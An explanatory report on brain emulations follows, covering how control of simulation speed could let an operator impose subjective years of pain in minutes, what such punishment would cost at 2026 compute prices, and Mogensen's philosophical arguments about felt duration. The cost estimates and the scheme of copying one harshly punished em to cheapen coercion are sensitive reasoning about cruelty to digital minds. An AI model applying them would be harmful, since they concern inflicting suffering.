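# Subjective time manipulation and simulated punishment of emulated minds

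## Emulated minds and control over their speed

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as the person with that brain would. Making one would require scanning the brain, reconstructing its neurons and their connections, and simulating their activity on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human, or convincingly for an insect. Philosophers, economists and futurists have written about emulations anyway, because a mind in software would have properties no person has had. Its owner could copy it like any other file, pause and restart it, or run it faster or slower than the original brain. Some of these writers noticed that whoever controls the hardware (the operator) could make an emulation live through years of solitude or pain while a few minutes pass outside.

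*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target by any means, while an emulation must do so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation that is not an emulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for simulated punishment because an operator could get the diary model to plead convincingly for mercy, but the pleading would be poor evidence of suffering.

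### Why an operator could set the speed

Chemistry fixes the pace of a living brain, because ions take time to cross membranes and transmitters take time to diffuse. The speed of a computer model depends instead on the hardware running it. The program takes the state of every neuron, computes the state a short step later, and repeats. If each step represents one millisecond of brain activity, hardware that computes a thousand steps per second runs the model at human speed. At a million steps per second the model runs a thousand times faster, and at ten it runs a hundred times slower. The sequence of states is the same in all three cases, so the emulation could not tell them apart without access to an outside clock.

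If the operator halts the program, the mind pauses, and when the program restarts, the mind continues with its next thought. If the operator saves the mind's state and loads it on a second machine, the result is two minds that share memories up to that moment and live separately afterwards. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulated minds ("ems"), Hanson (2016) expects that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. An operator with access to that archive could restart any saved version.

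The operator has equally complete control over what an emulation perceives, because the operator's software generates or relays all of its sensory signals. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky, who calls emulations "digital people", describes a virtual hand on a virtual stove. The environment sends the signals that correspond to a burn, and the emulation cries out and pulls the hand away. In a companion Cold Takes piece, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, he concludes that whoever controls such an environment could have "almost unlimited control" over the person in it. He adds that the same power could protect people, since a designer could make it impossible to transmit the signals of a punch or a gunshot.

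One practical constraint is that the surroundings have to keep pace with the mind. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human and watching the real world through a camera would see something close to a still photograph. To fill its subjective years with events, the operator would have to simulate those events at the same speed, which would take much more computing than simulating an empty room.

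### Speed factor, subjective time and clock time

Clock time is time as measured outside the emulation. Subjective time is time counted by the mental activity that the emulation goes through, on the scale of a human brain at normal speed. The speed factor is the ratio between them:

speed factor = subjective time ÷ clock time

A speed factor of 1 is human speed. The time a sentence would take in the outside world is its subjective length divided by the speed factor. The table shows this calculation for a year of 365 days.

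| Speed factor | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one clock hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 years | 3.6 seconds |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | about 6 weeks |
| 52,560 | 10 minutes | 6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 114 years |

The factor of 52,560 is used because it fits a year, which has 525,600 minutes, into exactly ten minutes. At a factor of 1,000,000, a thousand subjective years take a little under nine hours.

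Subjective time does not measure how long an experience feels. An hour in a dull waiting room and an hour in good company are the same amount of subjective time, although the first feels longer. Philosophers also dispute whether a subjective year that passes in ten minutes of clock time is as bad for the sufferer as an ordinary year, and calculating subjective time does not settle the question.

Running a mind fast also isolates it. If a person outside takes one minute to answer a question, a mind at factor 1,000 waits almost 17 subjective hours, and a mind at factor 1,000,000 waits nearly two years. Hanson calculates that ems at factor 1,000 need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals from farther away arrive later than a normal reaction would. In proportion, the limit at factor 1,000,000 would be about 15 meters. An operator could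 therefore impose solitary confinement just by running one mind very fast and no others at the same speed.

### What an operator could do with this control

Most writers focus on speeding up a mind in an empty or painful environment, where a sentence can last far longer for the mind than for anyone outside. Slowing or pausing a mind has roughly the reverse effect. It need not hurt, but it takes away the time to respond. Emulations run at 1/1,000 of normal human speed would have 8.8 subjective hours to notice, discuss and resist whatever the operator did over a year.

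Copying an emulated mind increases the number of sufferers without lengthening each one's sentence. If an operator runs a thousand copies through one day of pain each, the total is about 2.7 years of pain, but no copy experiences more than a day of it. Comparing this with a single mind suffering for 2.7 years requires a view on whether pain adds up across persons, which the speed factor does not determine.

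An operator could in principle threaten any of these things without running anything, because a threat depends on what its target believes. The target might be the emulation itself, another emulation that cares about it, or a living person whose brain scan the operator holds.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the punishment idea is *Enhanced punishment*, a 2013 post by the philosopher Rebecca Roache on an Oxford ethics blog. A British court had just given life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years each, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and killed. Roache assumed that retribution was appropriate and asked whether technology could make such sentences more severe. She listed longer lifespans, mind uploading, drugs and other means of making time seem to pass slowly, and robot prison officers. Borrowing a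 figure from Bostrom, she wrote that an uploaded mind running a million times faster than normal could serve a 1,000-year sentence in "eight-and-a-half hours" (8.8 is closer). She seriously doubted that philosophers would ever settle the questions of personal identity well enough to make this feasible, and in March 2014 she added a note that she did not advocate the punishments she had described.

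Roache imagined a court as the operator, while Hanson is more concerned with thieves. In his scenario, some ems let anyone copy and run them, but most fear "mind-theft as a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets, and lost investments". He thinks many strategies would be available to prevent it. However, the owner of a stolen copy may never notice the theft, and cannot be sure of having recovered every duplicate.

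In the Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky worries that a bad property rule could be enough to allow the abuse of digital people, even without a court or a thief. If server owners could run whatever they wanted, people might make digital copies of themselves, experiment on them, force them to work, and even release them as open-source files, so that anyone with a server could make and abuse more. He contrasts this with a scenario in which the law treats digital people as persons. A server's owner could not significantly change their environment without their consent, and would have to stop running anyone who asked to stop existing. This last rule would also protect against long punishments, since a mind facing a thousand subjective years could end the run on the first day.

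All three were reasoning about a technology that did not exist. Computers can run a program at different speeds, but the idea that a program could be a person is a conjecture, and the evidence so far comes from brains much smaller than a human's.

### How far brain emulation has got

As of 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism's brain at once with single-neuron, single-spike resolution. Maps of the wiring were further along. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and had imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish several times. The largest dense reconstruction for the mouse was a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction was of a similar volume, in which people had fully checked 104 neurons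 out of about 16,000 identified cells. A scan of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the model ran at 1/120 of biological speed for about five minutes of biological time. At that rate a subjective year would take 120 years, and the model would have to run 120,000 times faster to fit one into 8.8 hours. The model was not an emulation of anyone's mind, because the team extrapolated its wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer synapses than a real one has. Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, still finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running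 on a computer, probably within the next few decades. According to the report, the main hardware bottleneck for simulating mammalian brains is memory and the links between processors, not raw calculation.

The news of 2026 has mostly been about flies. In March, the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems announced in Andregg (2026), *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, that a simple model built on the fly connectome was controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". The rebuttal *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes how the system worked. An event such as virtual dust on the antennae activated sensory neurons in the model, which then ran for 15 milliseconds of fly time. The software read a small, hand-picked set of neurons and turned their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom", and controllers that other researchers had already trained moved the legs. A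 three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

An experiment published in August strongly supports this objection. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm, an animal without legs, to the simulated body of a fly, and trained a neural network to translate between the two. The fly walked very realistically. Lifelike behavior is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a real test must check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's.

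By September a new connectome of the male fly was public, this time with the nerve cord that carries signals to the legs, and hobbyists were using it to play video games. Some onlookers were uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code he could find. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reports that most of the demos do not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber demo had learned a single track and hardly used its visual input. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious.

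Specialists' expectations fit this record fairly well. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. Respondents gave a median probability of 88 percent that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, compared with 70 percent for machine-learning systems. They gave brain simulations only a 15 percent chance of being the first kind of computer system to have it, compared with 50 percent for machine learning. The 15 percent is the chance that brain simulations come first, not the chance that conscious emulations ever exist. Both estimates for brain simulations are probably high because, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, the sample likely overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

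### Whether an emulation could suffer

From here on, this report assumes that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a person is conscious and can suffer as that person would. Karnofsky's main argument for this, in the Cold Takes FAQ, is a thought experiment in which the neurons in a person's brain are replaced one by one with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals. The person's behavior stays the same throughout, including everything they say about their experience. Karnofsky argues that if experience faded along the way, the person would notice and could remark on it, but by stipulation their behavior doesn't change. The result is a brain made wholly of digital parts whose owner never noticed a difference.

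The step about noticing is weak. Somebody who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue can answer that experience might fade while the reports continue unchanged, because the reports are stipulated to stay the same whatever happens to the experience. For the same reason, an emulation's claim to be conscious proves little either way. Functionalism, the view that what matters is the pattern of processing and not the material, is the most popular position among philosophers of mind, but there is no consensus. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, 36 percent accepted it or leaned toward it.

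The economist Bryan Caplan denies that emulations would be conscious. If he were right, a thousand-year sentence from Roache's court would punish nobody. An unconscious emulation would still believe itself conscious, as Cold Takes points out, and could still do a person's work. It would also beg, comply or break down wherever the original would have, so an operator could still test whether threats change how emulations behave. Threatening living people with the punishment of their copies would also still work, as long as they believed the copies would feel it.

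## What a subjective year of punishment would cost

Running a 1,000-year sentence in less than nine hours does not by itself reduce the computation required. A mind running twice as fast needs twice as much computing in each clock second but finishes in half the time. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If he is right, a subjective year costs the same at any speed in that range.

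Suppose a brain model needs N operations (additions or multiplications) to simulate one second of brain activity, and each operation costs p dollars. A subjective year has T = 31.5 million seconds. At speed factor s the computer performs N × s operations per clock second, and the year takes T ÷ s clock seconds, so the bill is

N × s × (T ÷ s) × p = N × T × p

and the speed factor drops out.

Roache wrote that a fast sentence would be "much cheaper for the taxpayer", but she was comparing it with extending a living criminal's life so that he could serve 1,000 years in real time. The saving comes from not needing food, cells or guards, and an emulation serving 1,000 years at human speed would not need them either. Speed does reduce costs that depend on how long the run takes in real time, such as a supervisor's wages.

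### How much computation a brain needs

Nobody knows the value of N. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because it is unclear how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. The simplest common model of a neuron adds up incoming charge, lets some of it leak away, and fires at a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A model that tracks the cell's ion channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. For 86 billion neurons, the simple model needs around 10¹⁵ operations per second and the detailed one around 10¹⁷, excluding the computation for synapses and for the branching shape of each cell.

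In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. A model of groups of neurons would have 10¹³ connections, each needing one operation a hundred times per second, for a total of 10¹⁵ operations per second. A network of individual spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸. Modeling the electrical behavior of every part of every cell would involve 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing a thousand operations per step at 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²². If the cell's chemistry matters too, the estimate rises to 10²⁵ or more.

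Other writers favor the low end. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. Neither figure is an estimate for emulation. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and the 2026 paper uses its figure as a unit of comparison and states that it makes no claim about reproducing a mind. A computer could match a person's abilities without reproducing the person the operator wants to punish, so 10¹⁵ is probably too low for this purpose.

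### The bill at 2026 prices

Nvidia's H100, a processor that many companies rent for AI work, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision that AI uses, and fewer at higher precision. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives rents of about $2 to $12 an hour, with most offers between $2 and $7. Narahari wrote it for a company that rents out H100s, but IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports a similar range, $1.38 to $12.29. At $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table applies that price to three of the roadmap's estimates.

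| Operations per second of brain activity | H100s needed at human speed | One subjective hour | One subjective year | 1,000 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2 | $17,500 | $17.5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $2,000 | $17.5 million | $17.5 billion |
| 10²² | 10 million | $20 million | $175 billion | $175 trillion |

A prison place in England and Wales costs roughly £50,000 a year, or about $65,000. A subjective year would cost about a quarter of that at 10¹⁵ operations per second, 270 times that at 10¹⁸, and 2.7 million times that at 10²². The two costs are equal at about 4 × 10¹⁵, so Roache's claim about the taxpayer holds at current prices only if the true figure is near the bottom of the range. Disagreement over hardware prices hardly matters by comparison, because the most expensive H100 rents for about nine times as much as the cheapest, while the estimates of N in the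 table differ by a factor of ten million.

These sums also assume that the processors always work at full speed, but in brain simulation they run far below that. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The program sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1 percent of the nodes' combined peak of about 2,200 quadrillion for high-precision arithmetic. If an emulation used rented processors as inefficiently, every figure in the table would be about a hundred times higher.

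The Fudan simulation allows a rough check. At the speed it reached, simulating one subjective year would have taken its 14,012 graphics processors 120 years, or 14.7 billion processor-hours. Older processors rented for a median of $1.06 an hour in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. If that price is fair for the Fudan processors, the year would cost about $16 billion, some 900 times the table's figure for a spiking network.

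### Where cost stops following speed

Memory does not fit the simple formula. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out the reasoning that Hanson used to estimate how slowly an em might run. An em that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power, but it needs the same amount of memory to hold the contents of its brain. The operator pays for that memory for as long as the run lasts on the clock. The cost of a subjective year is therefore closer to

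C + M ÷ s

where C is the cost of the computation and M is the cost of holding the mind in memory for one clock year. At high speeds the second term nearly vanishes. As the mind slows down it grows, until memory makes up most of the bill and further slowing saves almost nothing. From the prices of the time, Hanson put that point somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, Grace notes, a mind running since the beginning of the universe would have lived for about a year. An operator who slows minds down to keep them from reacting can thus save nearly the whole cost of running them.

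Hanson's proportionality is a forecast about specialized future hardware. It fails on the processors that people rent today, where memory dominates the cost up to much higher speeds. The roadmap's 10¹⁵ estimate goes with 50 terabytes of data, which would fill 625 H100s at 80 gigabytes each, although one H100 could do the arithmetic at human speed. The other 624 would add only memory, and a subjective year would cost about $11 million. If the operator ran the same mind 625 times faster, all the processors would be busy and a subjective year would cost $17,500. Speeding up a mind on this hardware would therefore save money until the processors were all busy. A spiking network of 8,000 terabytes would need 100,000 processors, and memory would dominate its cost until it ran a hundred times faster than a human. The operator could keep the data in cheaper storage, but then the processors would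 have to fetch the data for each synapse fast enough to keep up with the brain.

CerebroSim also ran short of memory, and its full model needed at least 4,608 nodes. The program can regenerate synapses from a random-number formula whenever it needs them. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22 percent of the baseline in a test on a small part of the brain. This works because the model draws its wiring at random and never changes it. An emulation of a real person would have to store each synapse individually. It would also have to change the synapses as the mind learned, because otherwise the mind could form no lasting memory of its punishment.

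Dividing a brain among more machines speeds it up until the machines spend their time waiting for one another's signals. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies this communication as the main bottleneck in large simulations of simple neurons. When Feng and colleagues spread a half-brain model over eight times as many nodes, from 2,304 to 18,432, it ran only about 5.7 times faster, so each simulated second used about 40 percent more machine time. But their full-brain model lost only 6 percent in efficiency when they quadrupled the number of nodes.

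Beyond a certain speed, spending more money does not make the simulation faster. A message on that supercomputer takes at least 1.07 microseconds to reach a neighboring node. If the nodes have to exchange signals once per simulated millisecond, the simulation cannot run faster than about 930 times human speed, even if the calculations take no time. A thousand-year sentence would then last about thirteen months. Designers could relax the limit by keeping closely connected neurons on the same node. But Roache's scenario, in which a thousand-year sentence passes in a working day, requires a speedup of about a million. A simulated millisecond would then last one nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimeters, so the hardware would have to be far more compact than any supercomputer.

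### What would lower the bill

The roadmap estimated that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, the $17.5 million year would cost $17,500 after 11 to 19 years, and the $175 billion year would fall to the same price after 26 to 45 years. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 40 percent as demand for AI soared. In Sarı's index, the median rent for the group of processors that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the price of an operation can fall while rents rise. However, anyone who wanted to run emulations would be bidding against AI companies for the same machines.

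A bare environment saves a substantial share of the computation only if the brain itself needs relatively little. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, which is substantial beside a brain that needs 10¹⁵ but negligible beside one that needs 10¹⁸. Pain needs little extra computation, since the software only has to activate the simulated pain receptors. Every other real mind in the environment needs as much computation as the prisoner, and Hanson thinks that intelligent artificial characters would usually be too expensive to include. The cheapest sentence is therefore solitary confinement in a sparse room. The roadmap suggests that a person would probably find such a place confining or short of stimulation even if it weren't intended as a punishment.

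An operator could also shorten the punishment. If an hour of pain frightens a mind as much as a year does, the operator can cause the same fear for 1/8,760 of the price.

Copying would lower the cost further. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggested raising one em under very harsh punishment, then making many copies and pretending that the punishment would continue. Each copy would remember the harsh treatment, but the operator would have paid for it only once. A $17,500 year spread over a thousand copies comes to $17.50 each. Hanson makes the same point about job training, which gets cheaper when an employer trains one em and copies it. The method saves money only if the punished em is still worth copying, because the copies would inherit any damage as well as the fear.

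### The work that punishment displaces

The cost of inflicting the punishment also includes the work the operator gives up. Hanson predicts that once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, and there are a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, almost all em wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. When an em earns much more than it costs to run, someone can profit by running another copy, and the extra copies push wages down.

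In that economy, hardware that runs a punished mind for a subjective year could have run a worker for just as long, whatever the speed. A worker sped up by a factor of a million and punished for a subjective year is away from its colleagues for only 32 seconds, but in that time a worker could have done a year of work on the same hardware.

Rent and lost labor overlap, so adding them would count part of the cost twice. If the operator can rent more hardware at the market price, the other workers can keep working and the punishment costs only the extra rent. If no more hardware is available, the operator loses what a worker would have produced in that year, which on Hanson's forecast is worth up to about four times the rent. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 2026 prices, inflicting a subjective year of punishment would thus cost between $17,500 and $70,000.

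Whether that is a lot depends on the operator's profit per worker. Suppose the operator owns the workers, pays them nothing, and sells their output for four times their running cost. The profit is then three times the running cost, so a subjective year of punishment on rented hardware uses up four months of one worker's profit. The same reader on Overcoming Bias imagined ems that earn only 0.1 percent more than they cost. Punishing one of these ems for a year would use up a thousand years of its profit, and an hour of pain would take about six weeks of nonstop work to recover. Monitoring alone would use up all the profit if it cost 0.1 percent as much as the em itself. This supports Hanson's view that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, unless threats of pain raised output by more than they cost.

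### When punishment would be nearly free

If emulating a brain takes only 10¹⁵ operations per second and the hardware runs efficiently, an hour of pain costs about $2, and many private individuals could afford to inflict a year of it. They could do so purely out of spite, since they would not need to earn the money back. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, almost no individual could afford a year, but a company or a criminal gang could afford an hour. At 10²², only a rich state could pay for a year, and a thousand years would cost more than the world economy produces in one. The higher estimates are at least as plausible as the lowest for a faithful emulation, so we can't assume that long punishments would be cheap at 2026 prices. If prices fell for long enough, long punishments could become cheap even at the highest estimate.

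Even with cheaper hardware, if wages fall along with hardware costs, as Hanson expects, a year of punishment would still displace about a year of work, and a thousand-year sentence about a thousand years of it. Using idle machines would save only roughly half the usual cost, because Hanson expects ems on energy-efficient hardware to spend about as much on power and cooling as on renting the hardware. Punishment in such an economy is nearly free only when it is brief, when many copies share the memory of it, or when the threat is believed enough that the operator seldom has to carry it out.

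## Whether a year run in minutes is a year for the sufferer

An operator pays about the same for a subjective year of punishment whether it takes ten minutes of clock time or a full year. Whether the emulation suffers as much in the ten minutes is a separate question. The usual answer is yes, because the emulation has the same experiences either way. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the reasons people give for this answer are poor.

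### The principle of subjective rate of time

In a 2014 handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine that an upload (their word for an emulation) commits a crime and is sentenced to four years in prison. The court could mean four years by the clock or four years of the upload's subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, four clock years would contain 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would take about a day and a half. They also ask whether a rescuer should help a fast AI before a human in equal pain, since the AI goes through more pain during each second of delay.

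"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that wherever the length of an experience matters morally in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". The paper states this principle but does not argue for it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) rely on the principle in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being out of a given amount of resources than humans can. Speed is one way to become one. If a digital mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they write, subjective time seems to be the correct measure of the well-being it gains. Their support for this is a citation of the 2014 chapter.

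The same reasoning applies to suffering. An emulation in constant pain, sped up by a factor of 1,000, would suffer as much in a calendar year as a thousand people in equal pain. Shulman and Bostrom note that the gains from speed can go to individuals who already exist, so they matter even to people who think ethics should give no weight to creating new lives. Likewise, the harm from speed falls on an existing individual, unlike the harm from copying.

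### Running fast and feeling slow

When an operator raises the speed factor, everything in the emulated brain speeds up together, including the pain, the thoughts about it and any internal sense of time, so a prisoner in a virtual cell that runs at the same speed would not notice the change.

Fear, boredom and drugs can make time seem slow, but they leave the brain running at its normal speed. A stimulant may make a person's thoughts race so that an hour seems like three. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the basic computations in the person's neurons probably still run at about the usual rate. The brain jumps more quickly from one thought to the next and spends less subjective time on each, so an hour still contains an hour of subjective time.

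In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen distinguishes felt duration, the experience of time passing at some rate, from judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed. A person watching the clock through a dull meeting can know exactly how long it has lasted and still feel it drag. Beliefs alone do not seem to make a pain better or worse. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted five has still had six minutes of pain. An operator who hung a false calendar in a prisoner's cell would change the prisoner's judged duration and might add to the prisoner's despair, but would not add any days of pain.

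### What experiments on time perception have found

Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether fear speeds up perception by dropping volunteers 31 meters into a net. Each volunteer carried a small display that flickered between a digit and its negative image, slightly too fast to read on the ground. If fear sped up perception, the volunteers should have been able to read the digits as they fell. They read them no better than before, but they judged their own falls to have lasted 36 percent longer than other people's. The experimenters concluded that the apparent slowing came from memory, since a frightening event leaves richer memories and so seems longer afterwards. According to Mogensen's 2023 working paper, the experimenters had expected the opposite result.

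Survivors of accidents often describe a greater slowing of time. Noyes and Kletti interviewed such people in the 1970s. A student whose steering had failed at 60 miles per hour told them the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes, and a majority of those interviewed said their thoughts had sped up. Because these are recollections, they don't show whether time felt slow during the accident or only seemed so later.

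Pain also makes people judge time as longer, but the measured effect is modest. In an experiment by Rey and colleagues, which Mogensen summarizes, people judged whether a signal lasting less than a second was closer in length to a short example or a long one. Pain shifted their judgments toward the long example by about a third of a standard deviation. Nobody knows whether this effect applies to an hour of pain, let alone a year.

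Other studies suggest that felt and judged duration are different. Droit-Volet and colleagues asked people how fast time seemed to be passing and tested how well they could estimate or reproduce the length of a tone. The two were unrelated for tones of up to half a minute, and a relationship appeared only over several minutes. A meta-analysis by Thönes and Oberfeld found that depressed people feel time passing slowly but estimate durations about as well as other people.

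We can infer little about fast emulations from the human evidence, because it comes from brains running at normal speed and the measured distortions are tiny compared with a 1,000-fold speedup. The evidence does suggest that a punished emulation might feel that its subjective year lasted longer than a year, for the same reasons a human prisoner would.

### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen (2025) denies that a pain is worse for the sufferer because it feels longer, if its intensity, its length by the clock and everything else that matters stay the same. He circulated the paper in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in November 2025.

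Mogensen starts from the premise that false beliefs about time make no difference to how bad a pain is, so if subjective time does make a difference, it must be through the feeling of time. But people have a poor grasp of that feeling. The psychologist John Wearden and his colleagues argue that when people report that time flew, they have often just looked at a clock and found it later than they thought. Mogensen therefore proposes to work out what felt duration consists of before asking whether it matters, and he examines the two accounts he finds most plausible.

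Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend a view called cognitivism. They think people sense the speed of outside events by comparing it with the speed of their own thoughts. In a car crash thoughts race, so the crash seems slow. This would explain why the falling volunteers could not read the display, since their thinking would have sped up but not their vision.

If cognitivism is right, a pain that feels long is one during which the sufferer thinks unusually fast. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thinking would make the pain worse. He accepts that racing thoughts can change how much a pain hurts, for example by drawing attention to it or making the person imagine the worst, but then the harm comes from greater intensity, which he is holding fixed. His conclusion is less obvious for suffering in a broad sense. If part of what is bad about torture is the dread and the wish for it to stop,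 someone who thinks faster may have more of both in the same minute.

**The quantum theory of felt duration.** Carla Merino-Rajme suggests that experience arrives in separate frames, like a film, and that each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer the more frames it takes up. Some evidence supports the existence of frames. Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts in opposite directions. Two shifts canceled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds. When there were three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two canceled, although the second and third were closer together. This suggests that the brain collects visual information in separate batches. The evidence is not decisive, and a critical review by White found it unpersuasive.

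Frame rates might also differ between species. A human sees a light as steady once it flickers about 60 times a second. A pied flycatcher can detect flicker at up to about 146 times a second, and for some insects the limit is above 200. If these animals have more frames per second, the quantum theory implies that they experience more felt time in a day than humans do.

Mogensen questions the seemingly obvious idea that more frames of pain means more pain. He argues that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. If an unbroken stretch of consciousness counts as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second, which he considers absurd. He therefore looks for a further reason why dividing a pain into more frames would make it worse, and finds two candidates.

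One explanation is that a mind with more frames would notice brief peaks of pain that a slower mind would blur together. This matters if severe pain is disproportionately bad. Suppose badness is the square of intensity. Two moments of pain at intensities 2 and 8 then have a total badness of 4 + 64 = 68. If the mind blurs them into two moments at intensity 5, the total is 50. But nobody knows whether blurred pain has the average intensity, and the explanation doesn't apply to steady pain, which has no peaks to blur.

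The other candidate is that consciousness flickers. If each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and is followed by y milliseconds of unconsciousness, extra frames could fill the gaps. They could increase the time spent in pain by a factor of at most

(x + y) ÷ x = 1 + y ÷ x

If the moments and the gaps were equally long, filling every gap would double the pain. Fitting a year's worth of pain into ten minutes would require a factor of 52,560, so a person in constant pain would normally feel it for less than two seconds a day. Mogensen also points out that this is an argument for clock time, because the pain gets worse by taking up more clock time.

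Neither candidate would make much difference to an emulation. A higher speed factor shortens the frames and the gaps in the same proportion, so the fraction of time spent in pain stays the same. The simulated pain signals speed up too, and the emulation perceives no more detail in them than it would at human speed.

More generally, this half of the paper does not address Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle. They explicitly separate subjective time from the perception of time, and a crash victim whose thoughts race is still at speed factor 1. In a fast virtual cell, thoughts and surroundings keep their usual pace relative to each other, so cognitivism gives no reason to expect time to feel slow. One could agree with everything Mogensen writes about felt duration and still think that a year an emulation lives through in ten minutes is as bad as an ordinary year. The part of his paper that bears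 directly on emulations is his reply to an argument about simulations.

### The argument from identical simulations

Mogensen imagines a woman, Simone, whose nervous system contains tiny probes that record all her neural activity from birth to death. People later use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If simulations can be conscious, every run contains the same experiences in the same order.

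Many people conclude that all the runs are equally good or bad for Simone, as far as her feelings are concerned. If so, clock time can't be the right measure, since it differs enormously between the runs. Mogensen considers two arguments for this conclusion, but denies that we have good reason to accept it.

The simpler argument is that Simone could not tell the runs apart. Mogensen replies that comparing two experiences moment by moment requires a rule for pairing up their moments. If we pair them by the clock, the runs are easy to tell apart, because half an hour in, the fast Simone may be middle-aged while the slow one is a newborn. If we pair them by stage of life, the runs are indistinguishable, but we have already assumed that subjective time is what matters.

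Two pains can differ in how bad they are even if the sufferer could not distinguish any moment of one from the paired moment of the other. Mogensen describes a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In a second case, the same constant pain lasts two seconds. If we pair each time t in the short pain with the time 2t in the long one, the mind could not tell any of the paired moments apart, yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one. This is a problem for anyone who tries to avoid choosing a pairing by saying that any will do if the sufferer cannot distinguish the paired moments.

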